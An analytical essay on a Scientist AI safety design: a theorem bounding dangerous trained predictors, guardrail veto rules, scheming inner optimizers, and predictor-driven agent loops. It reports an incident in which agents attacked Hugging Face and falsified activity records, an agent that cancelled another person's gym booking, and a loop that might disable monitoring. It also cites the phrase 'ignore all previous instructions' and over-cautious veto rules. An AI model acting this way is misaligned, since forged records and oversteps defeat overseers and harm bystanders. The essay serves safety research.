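The designer names a harmful event H, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down. A guardrail releases the Predictor's answers unless the Predictor forecasts too much added risk of H. The Predictor is dangerous if deploying it with this guardrail, rather than deploying a system that never answers, raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit. The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of H. For example, if H has a 1% chance when the system never answers and the limit is 0.1, a Predictor is dangerous when its guarded answers raise that chance above about 1.1%.

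This definition concerns a predictor's effects rather than its motives, so a network with no goals is dangerous if its mistakes allow enough harm. The definition also uses the exact posterior to judge how likely H is, so if the posterior underestimates a hazard, a Predictor that matches it exactly counts as safe.

Bengio and colleagues assume that the exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail. Under this assumption, a Predictor close enough to the posterior is also safe, and they offer this simpler result as a fallback for readers who reject the theorem. The theorem covers the intermediate networks produced during training, which matters because real training always stops short of the posterior.

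### The theorem and its proof

The training loss is zero when a Predictor matches the posterior on every query, and positive otherwise. The possible losses can be divided into narrow bands of equal width, such as 0 to 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.02. Before training, a network's random starting weights make some Predictors more probable than others. R_shell is the largest fraction of the probability in any one band that belongs to dangerous Predictors.

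Training can change the mix within a band. C_bad is a number large enough that, at every step and in every band, the dangerous fraction is at most C_bad times its starting value. The theorem states that at any training step

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To prove it, note that every Predictor falls into exactly one band, so

P(dangerous) = Σ P(band) × P(dangerous | band).

The last factor is at most C_bad times the band's starting fraction, by the definition of C_bad, and that fraction is at most R_shell. Each term is therefore at most P(band) × C_bad × R_shell. The band probabilities sum to 1, so the sum of the terms is at most C_bad × R_shell.

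If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion, whichever bands training ends up in. This bound applies to each step separately, so over a million steps, the chance that at least one of the networks is dangerous could be as high as one in a thousand. A developer who might release any of them therefore needs a stronger guarantee than one who commits in advance to releasing the last one.

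The proof is algebra and would work for any property of a network, including skill at chess. It holds even for a training process that always produces a dangerous Predictor. In that case, with the same R_shell, C_bad would be a trillion and the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies. The paper formally requires only that C_bad is finite and that training never reaches Predictors that were impossible at the start.

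In July 2026 LawZero said the result shows that, under clearly stated conditions, the chance of training a dangerous system is "extremely small". This is right only if one of the conditions is that the product of the two numbers is tiny. LawZero added that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. The fallback result supports this, because in it a Predictor becomes safe by approaching the posterior. The theorem does not show it, because its bound is the same for accurate and inaccurate Predictors.

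### Ten thousand errors or one

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, a Predictor acts as guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at the start. The chatbot would have to influence each of them gradually, and the guardrail would have to misjudge one reply after another as safe. Suppose this takes 100 misjudged replies for each of 100 users, and 1% of the networks in a band make any given error. If the errors were independent, the fraction of networks making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

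Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative and say that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of networks that produce the whole pattern, whatever the reason. But without independence, the calculation is not very informative. Suppose 1% of networks share a single flaw, such as treating a warm tone as a sign of safety, that causes all 10,000 errors. Each error still occurs in 1% of networks, and so does the complete pattern, because the exponent depends on how many independent causes the errors have.

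| Independent causes, each with probability 1% | Fraction of networks making all 10,000 errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^−20,000 |
| 100 | 10^−200 |
| 10 | 10^−20 |
| 1 | 1% |

Neural networks are probably near the bottom of this table, since they generalize by using the same internal features for many inputs. One plausible shared flaw in this design is the drift in meaning that Bengio named as possibly the programme's hardest problem. If "true" has come to mean "what informed people believe", and informed people wrongly believe a style of conversation is harmless, the guardrail will pass every reply in that style. The paper argues that semantic drift is dangerous only when it is systematically aligned with H, and that such alignment must be rare. But it may not be very rare, because one widespread mistake among experts is enough to produce it.

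An appendix replaces the chatbot calculation with a geometric one, treating a Predictor's errors on d queries as a vector in d-dimensional space. In the simplest version, every direction is equally likely, and a Predictor counts as dangerous if too large a share of the vector's squared length falls on the m dimensions that matter for H. With a million queries, 10,000 of them relevant to H, the average share is 1%. If the danger threshold is 2%, the paper's formula gives the fraction of Predictors that are dangerous as no more than about 10^−850.

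Now suppose a hundred underlying tendencies of the network determine all million errors, and one of them governs the errors relevant to H. The average share is still 1%, but about 16% of networks exceed 2%. The paper acknowledges that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors line up with directions in which many networks differ but have similar loss.

### From random networks to trained ones

Bengio gave an earlier version of the rarity argument in his 2025 talk, using the board game Go. If about one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. He proposed the logarithm of such a probability as a score for agency, and concluded that training was very unlikely to produce an agentic predictor by chance.

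Go also shows that we cannot infer from rarity alone what training will avoid. A network trained only to predict experts' moves gets no reward for winning, yet someone who plays its most probable move each time can beat many opponents. Random play would almost never achieve this, but training does because predicting experts well goes along with winning. Good predictors of any kind are also extremely rare among random networks, and training still finds them.

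The 2026 theorem improves on the talk by comparing only networks with the same loss. Requiring R_shell to be small is therefore much stricter than requiring that few random networks be dangerous. Suppose a network has to answer 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions correctly to reach a low-loss band. About one random network in 10^301 would do so by chance. If half of those networks were dangerous, no one would ever find one by drawing networks at random, but R_shell would be at least 0.5.

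Developers could in principle draw random weights until they got a network with low loss. This would take far longer than the age of the universe, but C_bad would be exactly 1, because selecting on loss alone leaves the mix within each band unchanged. Anyone who thinks that even this procedure might well produce a dangerous network is disputing R_shell, whatever they believe about gradient descent.

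Danger differs from skill at Go in that a dangerous Predictor has to be wrong about harm, which raises its loss. If the loss is close enough to zero, no dangerous Predictors are left, but it may have to be extremely close. Suppose there are a trillion equally weighted queries, 10,000 of them about the chatbot, and on each of those the posterior gives a 10% chance of harm while the network gives 0.1%. With logarithmic loss, these errors raise the average by about 4 × 10^−9 nats. The design gives safety queries extra weight, which increases the figure, but judgments about one chatbot would still be a small part of all safety queries. Real training would probably stop long before differences of this size mattered.

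### What training could add

The second premise is that training does not concentrate on dangerous networks. Bengio and colleagues argue that training has no direct way to find them because its objective is consequence-invariant. Training responds to factors such as gradients, remaining errors and the curvature of the loss, so it can favour dangerous networks within a band only if they differ from safe ones in these respects.

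The appendix writes the largest possible increase as e^K. According to the appendix, K should be of the same order as m, the number of independent errors that the harm requires, and should not grow with the far larger number of queries. In the geometric example, m was 10,000 and the dangerous fraction was at most e^−1,957. If K is a tenth of m, the bound is still about 10^−416, but if K equals m, the bound is far above 1 and guarantees nothing. If danger required half of the total error to fall on the relevant queries instead of 2%, the fraction would be about e^−807,000, and the bound would remain negligible for either value of K. The conclusion therefore depends on constants that the paper doesn't specify.

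There is also reason to expect some concentration of errors, because gradient descent tends to find patterns that cover many cases at once, which is much of why trained networks generalize. It is therefore more likely to reach one flaw that causes 10,000 errors than 10,000 separate flaws. Some shared flaws may even improve the fit. For example, if the dataset records experts' mistakes as facts, a predictor that equates truth with informed opinion will fit it better. Consequence-invariance cannot prevent this concentration, because nothing in the process rewards predictions for their consequences.

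One proposed test for the problem is to choose a harmless property to stand in for danger, take networks with matching losses, and check whether gradients or curvature predict which networks have the property. If they predict it strongly, K could be large. Another proposal is to add noise during training, which might dilute any accidental concentration, but the effect on C_bad is left to future study.

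### Optimizers inside the network

Training searches for a network with low loss, and that network may itself carry out a search with a different objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes this risk. Such an inner optimizer is the most worrying shared cause of errors, because a single objective could coordinate thousands of them and adapt them to circumstances.

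Bengio and colleagues reply that the origin of the errors doesn't matter, because an inner optimizer with goal H must still produce a structured pattern of wrong answers about harm, and the theorem counts every network with that pattern. This reply correctly counts inner optimizers in R_shell and C_bad, but it gives no independent reason to think that either number is small.

The paper also replies that the Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it cannot track the progress of a plan. This makes coordination harder but doesn't rule it out. The same weights answer every query, so the answers could be coordinated without communication, just as people who follow the same rule can act together without speaking. A query may also include a history of earlier queries, which could serve as memory.

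The other reply is that a scheming network's reasoning must show up in the Explainer's statements, or its wrong answers will raise the loss. Some beliefs may never be put into words, so the reply depends on the loss. The loss in the theorem covers every query, but training uses only a sample. If the network answers wrongly on a billionth of the training distribution and training draws a billion queries, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes none of the queries it gets wrong.

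*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that training might favour such a network. A consequentialist here is a system that chooses outputs for their results. In the discussion, one reader objects that the post's examples start with a finished agent locked in a box, whereas developers fit a model to past observations and extrapolate. The reply is that fitting past observations may itself select a consequentialist, because consequentialists are more general than collections of special rules.

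That argument is partly convincing. Accurately predicting what a chess player or a fraudster will do probably requires some ability to plan, so an accurate Predictor may well contain planning machinery. The Predictor can use this machinery to model other people without having an objective for its own answers, and training it to fit the data does not reward adding one. But once the machinery exists, a harmless network might become dangerous through one misdirected use of it rather than thousands of separate errors, which again puts the case near the bottom of the table.

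In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero states flatly that the training "does not produce a schemer", but also says that the assumptions would benefit from stress-testing. The second statement fits the evidence better. Consequence-invariant training has the substantial benefit of removing a known incentive to scheme, but the theorem does not rule out schemers.

### Theories that contain strategic agents

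A perfect approximation of the posterior could have a related problem. Paul Christiano raised it in 2016 for the universal prior, which favours short programs much as Bengio's prior does. Some short programs may describe universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could work out that someone elsewhere relies on predictions from this prior. They could then make part of their universe reproduce that person's data exactly, until a false answer to a query would serve their purposes.

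The theory that describes these beings fits every past record as well as the honest theory does, so only the prior can favor one over the other, however much data of the same kind is added. If the honest theory takes 1,000 bits to describe and the manipulative one takes 1,010, the honest one is about 1,000 times as probable. If the manipulative theory takes 990 bits, it is about 1,000 times as probable as the honest one. The spurious fourth theory in the pump example was a milder case of the same problem.

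Theorem 5.26 does not cover this case, because it defines danger by the posterior's own forecasts. Bengio and colleagues respond separately that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being one. If such a model came to dominate the posterior, they argue, people could find it by asking the Predictor to explain its data. A posterior that gave substantial probability to a malicious agent would also forecast the harm that agent does, and the guardrail would then withhold the answer.

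This works for an agent inside the world that the theory describes, such as a saboteur at the waterworks, but not for Christiano's agents, who want the theory to forecast safety. Their theory is meant to misdescribe our world, where the harm happens. The design's rule that future events must share a causal mechanism with past ones helps only a little, since a single mechanism can include a hidden condition, such as a date or the wording of a query.

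Still, this danger seems remote for any network that people could train soon. A theory that represents a universe with its own inhabitants, and works out what they would do, takes far more computation than an ordinary theory of pumps or medicines, so a limited network would probably never find it. But unlike most of the Predictor's errors, this one could get worse as the approximation to the posterior improves.

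### Evidence that can refute but not certify

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test the first premise. Researchers would initialize many networks at random and train many others independently, to see which loss bands each group occupies. They would then search for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands, especially those where training tends to end. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would be evidence against a small R_shell.

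An adversarial search that finds a dangerous network shows that one exists, which the theorem allows, but not that such networks are common, so it doesn't refute the bound by itself. Counting dangerous networks among independent training runs tests the final bound more directly. If the bound is one in a billion, the chance of seeing at least one dangerous network in 1,000 runs is at most one in a million, so a single case would be strong evidence that the claimed values are wrong.

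Finding no dangerous network proves far less, because very rare events are hard to rule out by testing. Supporting a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a dangerous network. The paper acknowledges that experiments alone cannot certify the claim. It points to methods from statistical physics for estimating how many states a system has at each energy level, and to a noisy form of gradient descent that could explore a band. Certification would still need a structural argument or properly calibrated sampling.

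*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, another forum post, examines an earlier Bayesian bound on harm, which requires the true theory to be among the candidates. It argues that checking this condition for an open-ended system amounts to checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which was the original safety problem. Measuring C_bad directly has the same difficulty. C_bad compares the dangerous fraction after training with the fraction before, so researchers would have to find out how often training produces dangerous Predictors, and if they knew that, they would not need the theorem.

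The theorem can still guide research by separating what random networks are like from what training does to them. Small artificial worlds would be a good place to start, because researchers can compute the exact posterior and recognise a dangerous Predictor in them. They could define a harm that requires ten particular errors, train thousands of small networks, and compare those with similar losses. If each error occurs in 1% of networks and the errors are independent, a given pair should occur together in 0.01%. If the observed figure is 0.5%, the errors mostly share causes and the huge exponents do not apply.

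A result close to 0.01% would be encouraging, but it would mainly be evidence about small networks. Inner optimizers may appear only in networks capable enough to plan, which are much harder to train by the thousand. Developers of a large Predictor will probably have to rely on a handful of training runs and extrapolate from smaller networks. *AI Safety* treats Scientist AI as one part of a wider system with independent verification and operational controls, which is sensible for a component whose failure rate nobody can measure.

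## Using the predictor to answer questions and veto actions

People receive a Predictor's answers only through the scaffold, which uses the Predictor's own forecasts of harm to determine which answers to release. This check depends on the Predictor's accuracy, so if the Predictor is flawed, the scaffold may release its mistakes.

### One query from start to finish

In LawZero's example of the process, a user asks whether three steps, X, Y and Z, will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor assigns this a probability of 55%.

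The Predictor can estimate the probability of success directly, in one pass through the network. Bengio and colleagues compare such a pass to human intuition, which is fast but can be incoherent. Alternatively, the Explainer can first propose relevant statements, such as "step Y yields enough material". Suppose the Predictor assigns this statement a probability of 0.6, and success a probability of 0.85 if the statement is true and 0.10 if it is false. The overall probability of success is then (0.6 × 0.85) + (0.4 × 0.10) = 0.55. With many statements, the system samples truth values instead of listing every combination. This takes longer than a direct answer, but the system can show the user the statements behind the forecast.

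The scaffold then checks for harm by querying the Predictor for two probabilities of the harmful event H, here a poisoning: one if the user receives the answer "55%", and one if the user receives no answer. LawZero supposes that the first probability is 30%. This is far too high, so the scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of a number.

The rule in the 2026 paper compares the two probabilities as log-odds. The scaffold withholds the answer if

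log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. If H has a probability of 0.02 when the scaffold withholds the answer and 0.05 when it releases it, the log-odds rise from −3.89 to −2.94, or by about 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 therefore blocks the answer. The second row of the table is the toxin example with an assumed baseline of 1%.

| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision at α = 0.5 |
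|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.95 | Withhold |
| 1% | 30% | 3.75 | Withhold |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | Release |

For rare events, the rule responds to the ratio between the two risks, so it blocks an answer that doubles a one-in-a-million risk. It is much more lenient about harms that are already likely, so it suits catastrophes better than everyday harms. However, the paper clips probabilities at a small floor to keep the log-odds finite. With a floor of 0.1%, an answer that raised the risk from one in a million to one in 2,000 would count as adding no risk, so the floor has to be well below any risk that matters.

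The check covers the number, but the system may also release the statements behind it. A user who learns that step Y is the weak point has learned much more than "55%", so a builder would need to check the explanation too. Withholding an answer can also reveal information. If the system answers "3%" for recipes that fail and withholds its answer for recipes that work, a user can submit twenty recipes and keep the ones that get no answer. Refusing every question on the subject would prevent this, but it would also block harmless questions.

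Withholding an answer is not always safe either. A hospital that relies on the system to warn of dangerous drug combinations may be worse off without one. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

### Small risks that add up

Checking each answer separately doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose H starts with a probability of 0.1%, and 50 answers each raise its log-odds by 0.09. If the check allows increases of up to 0.1, every answer passes. But if the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 4.5, from −6.9 to −2.4, and the probability of H reaches about 8%.

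The design allows the scaffold to include earlier queries in the context, but this alone doesn't solve the problem. Before the fiftieth answer, an accurate Predictor would estimate the risk at 7.6%, rising to 8.3% if the scaffold releases the answer. The rise in log-odds is still only 0.09, because both estimates already include the risk from the first 49 answers. To detect the accumulation, the scaffold would have to compare the current risk with the risk if it had never answered anything.

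To deal with this, Bengio and colleagues also assume that the exact posterior, used with the guardrail, stays within A_safe, the limit that defines a dangerous Predictor. This limit applies to the whole series of released answers. They say that the assumption does not follow from the rule for single answers, and that developers must check or assume it for each harmful event and each form of deployment.

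Bengio and colleagues suggest treating A_safe as a budget when the number of answers is limited. If the budget is 0.5, each of 50 answers can use 0.01. At a baseline risk of 0.1%, the Predictor would then have to distinguish a risk of 0.100% from one of 0.101%, which is probably far beyond its accuracy. A running budget seems more practical, since most answers have no bearing on H and would use none of it. Once the budget runs out, the system has to stop answering questions that bear on H until someone resets the budget. Bengio and colleagues leave resets and changing thresholds to future work.

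Even a budget requires knowing how the effects of different answers combine. Several answers that repeat the same information may have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects, while ten answers that are each harmless alone may together make up a complete recipe.

### Acting on the most alarming plausible theory

The 2026 guardrail averages over theories. Bengio proposed a stricter veto in his February 2024 post, which blocks an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proved theorems for rules of this kind in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They imagine a committee whose members' theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and that member could be outvoted. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member gives, its estimate will be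 at least as high as the correct one.

Real theories differ in plausibility, so the first theorem selects the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted probability of harm. For the pump, the products are 0.225 for T1, 0.10 for T2 and 0.15 for T3, so the rule selects T1. T1's predicted probability of harm is 0.9, which is high enough to block the restart.

The theorem states that, after enough data, the selected theory predicts at least as much harm as the true theory does. This is because the true theory then has the largest posterior, so any other theory with a larger product of posterior and predicted harm probability must predict more harm.

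The bound is guaranteed to hold only after enough independent observations from an unchanging source, and only if the true theory has a prior above zero. The guarantee gives no way to tell when there is enough data, and until then the bound can fail badly. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 1% and predicts certain disaster, while a rival has a posterior of 99% and predicts a 2% risk. Multiplying each theory's posterior by its predicted risk gives 0.01 for the true theory and 0.0198 for the rival, so the rule selects the rival and reports a 2% risk.

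The second theorem doesn't require independent data and covers every moment at once. The theories are ranked from most to least probable, and a theory stays on the list if its posterior is at least f times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any theory on the list predicts. With f = 0.05, all three pump theories stay and the bound is 0.9. With f = 0.4, only T2 stays, so the bound is 0.2 and the restart goes ahead.

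The bound holds at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided f is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior. This is because data from the true theory seldom count heavily against it. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If T1, whose prior is 0.5, is true, the guaranteed probability that the bound holds is just under 90% when f is 0.05 and just under 20% when f is 0.4.

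The condition on f is very strict when the prior favours short theories. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, its prior is about 10^−301, and f has to be smaller still. The list then includes absurd theories, such as one that copies the true theory but adds that the next restart of the pump will flood the town. If the addition takes 50 bits, this theory's probability stays at about 10^−15 times the true theory's until someone restarts the pump, because the two agree about everything else. The rule would have to block the restart. Similar theories exist for almost any new action, so a guardrail with a meaningful guarantee might allow almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

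The researchers tested the two cautious rules in a simulated game of up to 25 rounds. In each round, an agent chooses among ten actions whose average rewards depend on ten hidden yes-or-no values. Each combination of values is a theory, and there are 1,024, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. A reward above a set level causes an explosion and ends the game, so pursuing reward can conflict with safety, as a company's pursuit of profit can. Each guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a limit. Over 10,000 games, the researchers compared the two rules with the ordinary posterior average and with a guardrail that used the true theory.

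With a small f, the second rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With f near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed much like the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The first rule was about as restrictive as the second with a small f.

The cautious rules therefore had no clear advantage. But the test favoured averaging, because the researchers drew the hidden values from the same prior that the guardrails used, and averaging is calibrated in that case. The cautious rules should help more when the prior gives too little weight to a true and alarming theory, although they cannot help if the network has dropped that theory.

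Even the guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per round. At that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 rounds is 93%, so small risks can add up even when every forecast is correct.

A worst-case rule can also help prevent tampering with records, though the game does not test this. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs and another describes when the records show harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, and with a small enough f the rule will very probably keep both. If an agent then proposes to tamper with the records, the tampering can count as harm under the first theory, so the rule can block it. A rule that averages the theories might give most of the weight to the second and allow the tampering.

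Still, the 2026 rule seems the better compromise for most decisions. Suppose a theory with a posterior of 1% predicts that releasing an answer will certainly cause a disaster, and the other theories put the risk at 0.01% whether or not the scaffold releases it. The average risk after release is only about 1%, but the log-odds rise by 4.6, so the scaffold withholds the answer under this rule. The theory about the flooded town would have almost no effect on the average. Averaging also avoids a search for the most alarming plausible theory before every decision. The 2024 paper names that search as another open problem.

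### A predictor in a loop

The scaffold can also act on the Predictor's forecasts. A simple loop starts with a goal and a list of possible actions. It uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the goal and how much harm it might cause, carries out the best permitted action, adds the result to the context and repeats. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may then be an agent even if the Predictor is not. In their view, what matters is that the goals and the criteria for every choice are in code that people can audit.

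One objection is that this code may reveal very little about what the system will do. A scaffold could contain a single instruction to choose the permitted action most likely to achieve the goal. The choice then depends on the Predictor's forecasts, so an auditor can't predict it from the instruction alone. If switching off a monitoring tool makes a software update more likely to succeed, the loop may switch the tool off, even though nobody wrote that goal into the code and the Predictor has no preferences. The 2025 paper concedes that asking for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals even without a reward, and that the search for a plan may find loopholes in the safety rules.

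The objection is correct that the loop is an agent and that a capable one could be dangerous. Keeping the Predictor separate is still useful, because a disinterested Predictor has no goal that hiding a plan's side effects would serve. If the scaffold queries it about whether the plan will disable monitoring, the forecast should be honest.

The designers still have to ask about the right harms. *AI Safety* describes an Australian man who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, removed the person at the front of the queue, and was then unable to restore the reservation. A guardrail that checked only for deaths or loss of human control would have allowed this.

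Blocking an action also requires a safe alternative. The engineer can leave the pump switched off, but an agent halfway through an update may do more damage by stopping than by continuing. Bengio and colleagues say agents need a conservative default action, which has to suit the job.

The scaffold can also take its proposals from an untrusted agent and use the Predictor only to veto them. According to the 2025 paper, the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent. It also needs accurate information about what the agent is doing. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in cybersecurity tests exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another. A Predictor that received such a record could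 give an honest forecast about a command that the agent had not run. *AI Safety* therefore recommends controls outside the model, such as limits on permissions and a separate monitor. The monitor receives copies of the agent's actions and network activity through a one-way channel, and writes nothing to storage that the agent can access.

### Misuse

A Predictor with no preferences has none against helping a criminal. Bengio and colleagues list weapons design and tailored propaganda among the possible misuses.

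The guardrail should block many of these requests, and some familiar tricks may not work on it. LawZero points out that the words "ignore all previous instructions" would enter the system only as a record that someone wrote them. But an attacker could look for wording that makes the Predictor underestimate the harm, or split a dangerous question across several accounts. The scaffold could add up the risk only if it could link the accounts.

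The guardrail offers much less protection against the people who run the system. Because it is ordinary code, anyone who has the network's weights can delete it or change the definition of H. The 2026 paper suggests including the concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor among the harmful events, but an operator who wants that outcome would leave it out of the definition. Readable code would help an inspector see whether the guardrail was still there, but someone would need the authority to inspect it. The 2025 paper says that technical solutions will not be enough without measures such as laws and treaties.

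### Competing with agents trained by reward

Companies build agents to get tasks done, so a safer design will reduce the danger only if they are willing to use it. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system with a non-agentic Predictor can still search databases and run code, because the scaffold can do both. The Predictor could learn how tools behave from records of their past use. The 2025 paper adds that a system can use forecasts to design experiments without reinforcement learning. These arguments are plausible, but neither paper tests them against agents trained by reward, and the 2026 paper leaves the design of a full agent to future work.

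Such an agent would probably need much more computation for each step than an agent trained by reward, which can propose an action directly. Suppose the scaffold evaluates 20 actions using three questions for each, one about success and two about harm, and averages over 30 explanations per question. Choosing one action then requires at least 1,800 answers from the Predictor. Considering fewer actions or using direct estimates would save most of this computation but make the choices and the safety checks less reliable.

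Lack of skill may be a bigger problem. An agent trained by reward can practise a task thousands of times and learn methods that nobody has written down. The Predictor can't practise this way because it must not be rewarded for its effects on the world. It could learn from recordings of other agents' attempts, but someone would first have to build and run those agents.

These disadvantages matter less when people want a forecast and will act on it themselves, as in much of science. They also matter less for a guardrail, which has to assess only the action an existing agent proposes. With two questions about harm and 30 explanations for each, this takes at least 60 answers instead of 1,800. The 2025 paper suggests building an early guardrail by fine-tuning a frontier model. This would be quicker than training a Predictor from scratch, but the safety argument for a fresh network would not apply.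 Any guardrail would also slow the agent down and block some harmless actions, so companies will probably adopt one mainly where mistakes are expensive or the law requires it.
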